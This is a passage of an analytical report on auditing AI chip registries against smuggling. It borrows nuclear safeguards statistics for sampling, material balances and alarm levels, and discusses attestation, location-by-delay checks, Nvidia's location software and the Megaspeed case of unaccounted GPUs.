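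In a trial on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% interval: 98.5% to 100%). These results are encouraging but far from sufficient for a registry of millions. For illustration, an error rate of 1.2% would produce about 28 false mismatches in a sample of 2,300 honest chips. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes.

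Timing tests can also expose a weaker chip passed off as a stronger one. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long different parts of a chip take to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern distinguished a V100 from an H200 and a B200, because the three have different internal layouts. These delays would be much harder to fake than a model name, which a seller could flash onto an old chip.

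### Adding the quality of the test to the formula

The identification probability, q, is the chance that the test exposes a selected chip if it is missing, fake or swapped. A random check lands on such a chip with a chance of M/N and exposes it with a chance of q, so one check succeeds with a chance of qM/N. The detection probability for n checks is therefore

1 − (1 − qM/N)^n.

In the invented registry, M/N is 0.001, so about 2,300 checks with a perfect test give a 90% chance of detecting the diversion. If q is 0.25, each check has a one in 4,000 chance of detecting it, and the same 90% chance requires about 9,200 checks. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to q, so a perfect test takes less time overall than one that works a quarter of the time, even if each check takes three times as long.

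The formula assumes that each fake has an independent chance of being caught. That is reasonable if the fakes differ or if some inspectors are more careful than others. But 10,000 identical replicas will mostly pass or fail together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a label check can tell these replicas from real servers. The audit's detection probability then can't exceed 25%, even if inspectors check all 10 million entries. If the stickers are perfect, q is zero for a label check, and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any n.

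An inspectorate therefore needs to know how well its test detects the best fake that a cheater could afford. It could have a separate team hide fakes among real chips and count how many the inspectors find. If the team hides 20 fakes and the inspectors find them all, the 95% lower limit for q is about 86%, because a test with a lower q would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. This figure applies only to fakes of that kind, so the team should keep trying better ones.

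### Many quick tests and a few precise ones

Nuclear inspectors choose a test according to how much of an item could be missing. The IAEA calls it a gross defect if all or most of the material is gone, a partial defect if a substantial part remains, and a bias defect if only a small amount is missing. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, quantify these terms for three instruments that inspectors use on spent reactor fuel. Two detect the faint light that the fuel gives off under water, and the third maps its gamma rays.

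| Instrument | Smallest loss it exposes | Time per assembly | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | All the fuel pins | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital light viewer | 30% of the pins | 1 minute | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | A single pin | 7 minutes | 379 |

The checks in the table are for a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A state could get a significant quantity, 8 kg, by emptying four assemblies or by taking one pin from each of 384. The plan has a 90% chance of detecting any such scheme that takes the same number of pins from each affected assembly. Its measurements take about 53 hours, compared with about 128 hours if inspectors used the scanner for all 1,094 checks.

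A thief who takes less from each assembly has to tamper with more of them to steal the same amount, so the slow scanner is likely to check at least one of those assemblies even in a fairly small sample. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes the general form of this approach, which uses increasingly sensitive measurements on progressively smaller samples, and reports that it matches the IAEA's methods.

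An empty slot or a non-working replica of a chip would be a gross defect. A server missing some of its eight chips would have a partial defect, as would a slot holding a weaker chip. Bias defects have no real counterpart for chips.

A plan that mixes full tests with power readings could still work at the level of servers. Suppose a power reading exposes any server that has lost at least four of its eight chips, but inspectors can find smaller losses only by attesting every chip. A cheater who takes three chips per server has to open about 3,300 servers to get 10,000 chips. Full tests on about 860 servers would have a 90% chance of including one of these, and power readings on another 1,440 would cover the theft of whole servers. These figures are illustrative.

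The nuclear plan is efficient because a cheater has to tamper with more items to deceive the quick test, but a good fake removes that constraint. A cheater who wants 10,000 chips can take them from the same number of servers whether he leaves empty slots or replicas. If he takes 1,250 whole servers and leaves replicas with heaters inside to imitate the power use, only the 860 full tests can expose him, and together they have about a 58% chance of doing so. Krieger and colleagues leave out the equivalent trick with fuel, in which a state replaces pins with dummies that give a similar signal.

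Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming them by attestation. That makes sense if inspectors attest every selected chip that passes the screening. If they attest only a tenth of the sample, the effective sample size is only a tenth as large against a cheater who can forge convincing serial number labels.

### Video, return requests and signal delay

An inspectorate can also test chips without sending anyone to the site. The next table compares the three main ways to do it.

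| Method | What a pass proves | What it can miss | Likely false alarms | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote video | Someone showed a machine with the right label | Replicas, a staged room, a synthetic video | Dropped connections, unreadable labels | Cameras record customers' equipment |
| Return request | The chip was within a day or two's travel | Chips fetched back in time | Customs delays, lost parcels, damage on removal | Downtime and handling risk |
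| Signal delay | A device with the right key answered from within a certain distance | Chips that are off, in storage or in transit | Congested networks, outages, firewalls | Security of the outside connection |

Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras and walkthroughs in which an employee carries a camera and follows the auditor's instructions. Fixed cameras would sign their footage and film each other, so anyone who covered one would appear on another. During a walkthrough, the auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to play back an old recording or generate a fake one with AI.

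These precautions guard against faked video, but the alleged Super Micro replicas would have looked just as convincing on genuine video. The auditor could ask the employee to attest a chip on camera, but couldn't rule out a hidden connection from the server to the real chip elsewhere. Video seems most useful between visits, for example to see whether anyone has removed racks that inspectors have already tested.

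Under a return request, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a selected chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This works for chips in storage as well as running ones. Staff can attest the chip when it arrives, which is necessary because an owner could send a replica or put the right serial number on another chip.

The deadline also gives a cheater time to bring requested chips back. In the invented registry, 2,300 requests would include only two or three of the 10,000 missing chips, and a flight from southern China to Singapore takes a few hours. If he could return half of the requested chips in time, q would be 0.5 and the inspectorate would need about 4,600 requests. A 24-hour deadline would make this harder, but more honest owners would miss it because their parcels were delayed. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which would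 make it harder to post a chip from the wrong country.

Owners will probably object to removing a working chip from an expensive server. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centres replace failed chips anyway, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study. In the invented registry, 2,300 requests would affect 0.023% of the chips, about a twentieth of that rate. The comparison leaves out the server's other seven chips, which may have to stop while a technician works on it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the owner a replacement from a reserve stock.

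Delay checks rely on the fact that a signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. The chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2,

or 100 km for each millisecond. A chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the landmark. Slow answers prove very little, because the owner can always add delay, as can a busy network. A rule that looked for chips in China would therefore be easy to evade. Chips should instead have to prove that they are near their declared sites, which is a good reason to combine delay checks with a registry, as the think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends.

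The method can't test a chip that is switched off, in a box or on a truck. An owner could therefore declare diverted chips as spares in storage. The inspectorate should put chips that stop responding into a separate stratum and test them through visits or return requests, which also work for offline chips.

### What the 2026 trials found

Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of delay checks on H100s. The 2026 trials were also small. Alpay and Alpay used a public network of measurement devices to locate a few rented machines. With answers from 168 devices, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. With 167 devices, they could only place a V100 within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest useful landmark was farther away. An earlier attempt with 30 landmarks on a machine that was supposedly in Sofia couldn't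 even rule out Reykjavik.

These owners had no reason to cheat. A dishonest one could keep a small computer near the landmark and relay each question to the real chip over a fast private fibre. The relay adds delay, so inspectors can catch it only if honest response times vary very little. Alpay and Alpay argue that a hardware fingerprint would prevent this, because the nearby computer couldn't reproduce it. But Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds to compute. If that time varied by 0.1%, that could hide about 290 km of distance.

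Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the signal bypasses the owner's computers and network cards. In their simulation, honest answers over ordinary 5G took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. A low-latency version of 5G cut the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, which could still hide a move of about 260 km, and the system rejected every answer that came through a 300 km relay. The simulation had only one device on the network. A real system would need new chips and a private 5G cell at every site.

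Their time limit also rejects one honest answer in a thousand. If all 10 million chips in the invented registry were checked once a day, about 10,000 honest chips would fail every day (illustrative arithmetic). Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks, which should happen by chance to about one honest chip in a million. This assumes failures are independent, but a broken router could make a whole site fail at once.

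*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software delay checks as feasible in the near term but lists tamper-resistant hardware versions as still needing research. The trials seem to support that assessment. An inspectorate could start using delay checks soon to find careless smugglers, but shouldn't rely on them against a government.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence, an optional service it announced in December 2025. The product description covers inventory, health and integrity checks but doesn't explain how the software determines a chip's location. Around the time of the announcement, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator had asked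 Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, and Nvidia denies that they could.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the software, so that Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips the providers have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator controls the software and can disable or remove it. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of its location estimates.

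The industry's public position is more sceptical than Nvidia's recent announcements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

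## Balancing the books and measuring ordinary losses

Even an honest site will have some chips unaccounted for, and an inspectorate needs to know how many to expect before it can recognise a theft. It can find out by balancing the books, as nuclear plants have done for decades. This means taking the last count, adding the chips that have arrived since, subtracting those that have left, and comparing the result with a new count.

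### The balance at a nuclear plant

For each part of a plant and each accounting period, the operator calculates

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The table below shows one year's figures for a hypothetical plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The last two columns give an assumed standard error for each measurement. About two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true value.

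| | Plutonium | Standard error | In kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 1% | 1.0 |
| Receipts | 800 kg | 0.5% | 4.0 |
| Shipments | 790 kg | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Closing stock | 105 kg | 1% | 1.05 |

The MUF is 100 + 800 − 790 − 105 = 5 kg. The four errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the MUF is smaller than their sum:

√(1.0² + 4.0² + 1.6² + 1.05²) ≈ 4.5 kg.

With errors of this size, an honest plant would report a MUF of 5 kg or more about one year in seven, and a gain of 5 kg or more just as often, even though it can't create plutonium.

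This calculation treats the errors as random. A badly calibrated instrument is worse because its error is the same every year. If the plant overestimates its receipts by 0.5% for ten years, the false loss grows to 40 kg. Random errors of 4 kg a year would add up to a standard error of only about 13 kg over the same period.

The 800 kg of receipts is roughly what a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would get, by Cochran's figures. He puts the typical difference at 0.5% to 1% of throughput, which is 4 to 8 kg of plutonium for such a plant, or half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran concludes that a state with one could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. His estimate assumes that accounting is the only obstacle. The IAEA's model agreement makes accounting the main safeguard but adds seals and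 cameras, which can reveal a theft even if the missing amount is smaller than the measurement error.

The same agreement requires the IAEA to report the MUF for each area and period with its limits of accuracy. Readers can therefore see whether a loss of 5 kg is surprising.

### Two large gaps with innocent causes

Plutonium can also go unaccounted for without leaving the building. At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made plutonium fuel, the unaccounted-for amount had reached about 70 kg by 1994, or nearly nine significant quantities. Powder had stuck to surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Instruments outside the cabinets could detect the powder but couldn't measure it precisely. The operator had to clean out the equipment to recover the material, and didn't get the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg until late 1996.

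At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, a broken pipe spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained some 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, and none of it escaped from the cell. The leak probably began in 2004, but the operator didn't find it until April 2005, after the accounts had shown that too little material was reaching the tanks.

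In both cases the accounts correctly showed a problem, but not whether it was theft. Finding out took a camera inspection at THORP and more than two years of cleaning at Tokai.

### The same balance for chips

The chip balance needs more terms because chips can leave a site and come back:

expected stock = opening stock + new chips from the factory + imports + transfers in + chips back from repair − exports − transfers out − chips sent for repair − chips returned to the maker − chips destroyed.

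Subtracting the number of chips counted from the number on the books gives the number unaccounted for. Inspectors can draw up this balance for a site, an owner or a country. Worldwide, imports cancel exports and transfers cancel each other, so only production, returns and destruction change the total.

Chips in transit need their own account. If the sender removes a chip from its books on Monday and the buyer adds it on Friday, the chip is on nobody's books for four days. The registry should instead move it on Monday to a transit account in the name of whoever is responsible for it.

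As an illustration, suppose a site starts the year with 10,000 chips. It receives 400 by transfer and 20 from repair. It transfers 150 to other sites, sends 30 for repair, returns 15 to the maker and destroys 15. The expected stock is

10,000 + 400 + 20 − 150 − 30 − 15 − 15 = 10,210.

The inspectors count 10,198, so 12 chips are unaccounted for. They trace eight to a server that left the day before the count and find three at another of the owner's sites, where staff had forgotten to report their arrival. One chip remains unexplained.

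Inspectors can't rely on totals alone, because if an owner had sold 12 registered chips and installed 12 unregistered ones, the balance would still be zero. They therefore have to compare the two lists by identifier and record both the registered chips that are missing and any chips present that aren't registered.

Most terms in the balance involve another party that keeps its own records. A transfer between owners should appear in both owners' records, and the maker should have a receipt for every returned chip. For exports, Avellar and Grunewald describe electronic filings that US exporters must make before shipment and that BIS can see. They suggest matching these with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. Destruction is the hardest term to verify because the owner may be the only witness.

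### How many chips fail in a year

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald use comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,056 of its GPUs in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. The operators replaced 4 of the 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) in 895 days and 2 of the 608 H100s in 146 days.

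To combine these, we multiply the number of chips by the years observed. The A100s contribute 448 × 895/365, or about 1,098 chip-years, and the H100s about 243. Six replacements in 1,342 chip-years is 0.45% a year. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the 95% intervals in the table.

| Chips | Chip-years | Replaced | Annual rate | 95% interval |
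|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,098 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.10–0.93% |
| H100 | 243 | 2 | 0.82% | 0.10–2.97% |
| Both | 1,342 | 6 | 0.45% | 0.16–0.97% |

The H100s seem to fail more than twice as often, but this could easily be chance. If both models had the same true failure rate, at least two of the six replacements would be for H100s about 30% of the time.

In the invented registry, replacing 0.45% of chips a year means replacing about 45,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 97,000 (illustrative arithmetic). Even the lower end is above the goal quantity of 10,000. A single site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

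Replacements are much rarer than errors. Delta's chips had 58 uncorrectable memory errors and more than 10,000 errors in the unit that manages access to memory. A reset clears many kinds of error, so the chip stays in its slot and the registry needs no new entry. But the server may be out of service in the meantime, for 19 hours in one case. Cui and colleagues found that A100 servers were available about 99.4% of the time and H100 servers about 99.3%. At those rates, about 14 to 16 chips in a sample of 2,300 would be in servers that were down when the inspectors came. These chips would be in the right place but unable to pass an electronic test.

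Delta's replacement rate is probably too low for some data centres. Delta's H100s were in use only 41% of the time on average, and a company that had paid for thousands of them would probably use them more. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had interrupted its training of the Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine faults per 100 chips a year, or 20 times Delta's replacement rate. However, Meta counted interruptions rather than replacements, and some of those chips probably went back into use after a restart.

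The age and design of the chips may matter too. In an earlier version of the Delta study, most serious memory errors occurred while the operators were testing the machine, so a new site might have many write-offs in its first months and few afterwards. Cui and colleagues also found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100. They suspect that the H100's larger memory is the cause, and newer chips have even more memory.

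An inspectorate would do better to measure the failure rate itself, separately for each model and age of chip. To estimate a rate of 0.45% to within about a tenth of its value, it would need to observe some 86,000 chip-years, which nine sites from the invented registry would provide in a year. The inspectorate would need to count only replacements it had confirmed, since otherwise a dishonest owner could raise the normal rate by reporting false failures.

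### Late entries, typing mistakes and swapped boards

Failures aren't the only source of ordinary discrepancies. Chips also move, and the registry takes time to catch up. The number of chips caught in any such delay is

chips moved per year × delay in days / 365.

The table applies this to the invented registry, assuming a tenth of the chips move each year. The assumptions are illustrative, but the results show which delays matter.

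| Source | Assumption | Chips affected on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Late entries | 1 million moves a year, logged 3 days late | 8,200 |
| Transit | 1 million moves a year, 7 days each | 19,200 |
| Repair | 45,000 chips a year, away for 30 days | 3,700 |
| Mistyped identifiers | 1 entry in 1,000 | 10,000 |

Chips in transit or repair cause no discrepancy if the registry lists them correctly, but inspectors won't find them in a rack. Late entries do cause discrepancies, and a three-day delay makes about as many entries false as a diversion close to the goal quantity would. If owners had to report a move within a day, the number of false entries would fall to about 2,700. Such a rule would probably cost less than sending inspectors to trace thousands of discrepancies.

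A typing mistake usually leaves an entry with no chip and, nearby, a chip with no entry, often with identifiers that differ by a single character. Inspectors can match the two and correct the registry. A stolen chip leaves an entry with no unregistered chip to match it. Owners could avoid most typing mistakes by having the server report its chips' identifiers electronically.

Repairs can produce similar pairs. When a technician replaces a failed chip and forgets to log it, the old identifier is missing and a new one appears in the same slot. If he replaces a whole board of eight chips because one has failed, eight identifiers change. If every repair in the invented registry worked that way, 45,000 failures a year would change 360,000 identifiers, and seven in eight of the removed chips would still work. Those working chips are valuable, so the registry should track them to the repair shop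 and not treat the whole board as scrap.

An inspectorate can measure the rate of clerical errors during its first audits. If it checks 2,300 entries and finds seven that are wrong for innocent reasons, the estimated error rate is 0.30%, with a 95% interval of 0.12% to 0.63%. It should count an error as innocent only after finding the chip, or a record from someone other than the owner showing where the chip went. If it accepted the owner's word, a thief could pass off every stolen chip as a clerical error.

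### Checking write-offs

A false write-off is more useful to a cheater than a false location, because it removes the chip from the list that inspectors sample. An owner could report a working chip as dead, sell it and pass every later inspection.

Inspectors can close much of this gap with few checks by drawing a separate sample from the write-offs. Suppose owners in the invented registry write off 45,000 chips in a year, and 10,000 of those chips are still in use elsewhere. More than a fifth of the write-offs are then false, so ten random checks have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1,000 were false, about 100 checks would give a 90% chance. By comparison, finding 10,000 missing chips in the active registry takes 2,300 checks.

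These samples work only if the dead chips are still available to inspect. If an owner shreds a chip on the day it fails, the inspectors have only a certificate and perhaps some fragments. The registry could require owners to keep dead chips for, say, six months, or to return them to the maker. An owner who wanted to destroy a chip sooner would need an independent witness.

Dead chips are also harder to test than working ones. They can't sign a random number, so inspectors have to rely on markings and physical examination. A cheater could buy broken chips as scrap and put the identifiers of working ones on them. The maker is probably best placed to notice this, because it knows how it marks its chips and can check whether an identifier has already been returned. A weak test for dead chips means a low identification probability in the previous section's formula. But even if inspectors exposed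 only one false write-off in four, about 40 checks would be enough to catch the 10,000, provided that the fakes didn't all pass or fail together.

### What Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips show

The case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company mentioned earlier, shows how hard it is to draw up a balance without a registry. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000. The opening stock was zero, so the other terms of the balance must account for at least 50,000 chips, unless one of these figures is wrong.

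Ordinary failures can't explain the gap. Even if Megaspeed had owned all 136,000 chips for two and a half years, it would have replaced only about 1,500 at Delta's rate, or 3,300 at the top of the interval. If chips had failed permanently as often as Meta's had faults, it would still have lost only about 31,000.

Chips in storage or in transit could explain more of it, since Megaspeed might have bought chips before it had anywhere to install them. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* mentions a Bloomberg report that a data centre company in Malaysia had reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity once meant for Megaspeed. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, that is enough for about 34,000 chips. There could be an innocent explanation, that Megaspeed had the chips in boxes and lost the space it had planned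 for them. But Megaspeed may also have stopped needing the space because the chips had gone elsewhere.

The two figures also rest on different evidence. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, which someone had to convert into a number of GPUs. A mistake in converting either figure into GPUs would create a gap even if no chips had been diverted. So would Nvidia visiting some sites before the last shipments arrived.

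The answer matters for estimates of smuggling because this one unresolved discrepancy accounts for about two-fifths of the total in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. Epoch AI lists the 50,000 chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 80% are B200s, out of a total of roughly 282,000.

### The replies and the investigations

Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025. Megaspeed also denied wrongdoing that month. The Business Times quotes the company as saying that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, Megaspeed said the inspections and reviews had found no evidence of illicit transfers, and it accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect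 insinuations".

A clean inspection is weak evidence here unless the inspectors had a list of everything Megaspeed had imported. Without one, they could have found all 86,000 catalogued chips in place and learned nothing about the other 50,000. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that Megaspeed has not said what BIS examined, how many GPUs it owns or which models they are.

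Malaysia's trade ministry has since disputed part of the company's account. In November 2026 it said it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the ministry is working with customs officials to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Their findings would supply the export term of the balance, but the records may be incomplete because Malaysia has required permits for exporting high-performance US chips only since July 2025. Trade records cited by the Business Times show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Any of those chips re-exported before July 2025 would have needed no permit.

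Singapore has a related gap. Its home affairs ministry says companies under investigation bought servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. Singapore's books would balance either way, because every server that came in also went out.

The US investigation began before the Bloomberg report. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal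 investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their joint statement.

Nvidia's decision may not have ended Megaspeed's purchases. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* puts them at $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026, slightly more than the $4.6 billion that Bloomberg counted up to November 2025. The totals may not be comparable. But Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly also bought from another supplier, Aivres, so an auditor who relied only on Nvidia's direct sales could miss some of the chips Megaspeed received.

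Officials have published no findings on where the 50,000 chips are. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. His home minister disclosed that police had been investigating alleged diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, but declined to say whether they had found any. The Financial Times reported that US authorities had considered blacklisting the company but delayed a decision, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*.

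Megaspeed said in November 2026 that an American law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could settle much of the dispute if the firm records every chip's identifier and compares the list with the identifiers of the chips that Nvidia, Aivres and any other suppliers shipped. The firm would then know which chips were missing and could ask for each one's repair, transfer or export record. A count without identifiers would be far less useful, because Megaspeed could have bought or borrowed other chips to fill the gap.

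Since Megaspeed is paying for the census, outsiders will want to check it. If the firm reported that all 136,000 chips were present, government inspectors could test the claim by checking about 313 chips drawn at random from the suppliers' lists. If 1,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding a false entry.

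## Setting the alarm level and estimating what a cheater could hide

Honest owners write off some chips every year, and the number varies by chance. An inspectorate has to decide how far above normal that number must be to trigger an investigation. Lowering this alarm level leaves a cheater less room to hide chips but subjects more honest owners to investigation. Nuclear accountants face the same choice with plutonium, and chip auditors can use their calculations.

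### The alarm test

Let s be the standard deviation of the unexplained difference when nobody has taken anything. If such differences follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645 × s has a 5% chance of going off falsely at an honest site.

A loss of exactly 1.645 × s would trigger the alarm only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. For a 90% detection probability the loss must be larger by another 1.282 × s, since a normal variable falls further than that below its average 10% of the time. The smallest loss that the test reliably detects is

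1.645 × s + 1.282 × s ≈ 2.93 × s.

The hypothetical plutonium plant in the previous section had an s of 4.5 kg and a MUF of 5 kg. Its alarm level would be 7.4 kg, above the MUF, so nobody would investigate. A theft would have to reach about 13 kg, more than one and a half significant quantities, to have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm.

| False-alarm probability | Alarm level | Loss detected 90% of the time |
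|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 × s | 2.12 × s |
| 5% | 1.64 × s | 2.93 × s |
| 1% | 2.33 × s | 3.61 × s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 × s | 4.37 × s |

The IAEA glossary (2022) describes alarm levels of 2 × s or 3 × s on either side of zero, depending on how many false alarms the agency will accept. At 3 × s, an honest plant would almost never trigger the alarm, but the test would not reliably detect a loss below 4.3 × s.

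Raising the false-alarm probability from 5% to 20% quadruples the false alarms but lowers the smallest detectable loss by only about a quarter. Halving s would halve that loss without causing extra alarms. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, found a compatible result in a computer model of uranium fuel plants. They varied seven inputs, including the false-alarm probability. The inspectors' measurement capability, the goal quantity and the plant's throughput had the greatest effect on detection. The false-alarm probability was not among the main influences on detection or cost.

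### The limit at a large plutonium plant

A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles around 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to Bourgeois (2000), in *Fuel reprocessing*. Measurement errors at such plants have typically been about 1%. If the plant balances its books once a year, s is about 80 kg, and the smallest reliably detected loss is

2.93 × 80 ≈ 234 kg,

or 29 significant quantities. To bring the limit down to a single significant quantity, the operator would have to reduce the error to about 0.03%.

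Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a similar estimate for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that the limit there would be 246 kg. He required a 95% detection probability, which raises the multiplier from 2.93 to 3.29. The IAEA once used a relaxed goal based on this formula, but the term for that goal had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Some saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected it helped conceal how poorly the accounts could detect missing material.

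If the same plant calculated its material balance every month, only a twelfth of the plutonium would pass through in each period and the limit would fall to about 20 kg. That is still more than two significant quantities, and it ignores the errors in measuring what remains in the pipes and tanks. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study that, much like Miller's, found that the agency still could not confidently detect in time the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel facilities.

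These limits apply to the accounts alone, without seals, cameras or inspectors.

### The same test applied to write-offs

Chips in a rack don't need an alarm level of this kind. The IAEA expects a MUF of zero wherever a plant handles only sealed items, and investigates any other result. A chip inspectorate can likewise investigate any chip missing from its slot. Write-offs do need an alarm level, because some chips fail and nobody knows exactly how many failures to expect.

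At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, owners in the invented registry write off 45,000 chips annually. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of that number, about 212. The alarm would go off at about 349 write-offs above the expected number, and the smallest reliably detected diversion would be about 620 chips. This arithmetic is illustrative, as are the other figures for the registry below.

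That would be an excellent result if the inspectorate knew the true failure rate. Suppose instead that its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Across 10 million chips, this adds an uncertainty of 5,000. The two kinds of uncertainty combine as

√(212² + 5,000²) ≈ 5,000,

so the limit rises to about 14,600 chips, well above the goal quantity of 10,000. Even with a 20% false-alarm probability, it would be about 10,600. At 5%, a cheater who reported 10,000 working chips as dead would have roughly a 64% chance of triggering the alarm.

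The total can also look normal despite a diversion. If the true failure rate were 0.35%, owners would write off 35,000 dead chips, and a cheater could report another 10,000 working chips as dead to reach the expected 45,000. The ESARDA course book similarly warns that an acceptable plutonium balance doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, because errors can cancel out.

An uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points is also optimistic today. The supercomputer study behind the 0.45% rate recorded only six replacements, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 percentage points. The limit would then be about 53,000 chips, more than the expected number of write-offs. With the 86,000 chip-years of data recommended in the previous section, the limit would fall to about 6,700. This assumes that next year's chips fail as often as those in the data, which is doubtful when a new model arrives every year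 or two.

### Why a larger registry does not help

Averaging over more chips reduces the effect of luck, because some sites have more failures than expected and others fewer, and over thousands of sites these differences mostly cancel. But an error in the assumed failure rate affects every site, so the resulting error in the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the registry.

| Chips in the registry | Limit from chance alone | Limit with an uncertain failure rate |
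|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 (0.02%) | 1,500 (0.15%) |
| 10 million | 620 (0.006%) | 14,600 (0.15%) |
| 100 million | 2,000 (0.002%) | 146,000 (0.15%) |

This is a systematic error, like that of a badly calibrated scale, and as the IAEA notes, repeating a measurement doesn't reduce it.

Comparing similar owners avoids part of the problem. An owner with 100,000 chips should write off about 450 a year, with a standard deviation of 21. With similar owners as the baseline, an auditor could reliably detect an excess of about 62, whatever the true failure rate. However, honest owners may differ because some run their chips harder or hotter. The comparison also fails if many owners cheat by the same amount, because no site stands out. Ten false write-offs at each of the 1,000 sites would supply 10,000 chips while raising the typical site's total only from 45 to 55.

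### What could escape the presence checks

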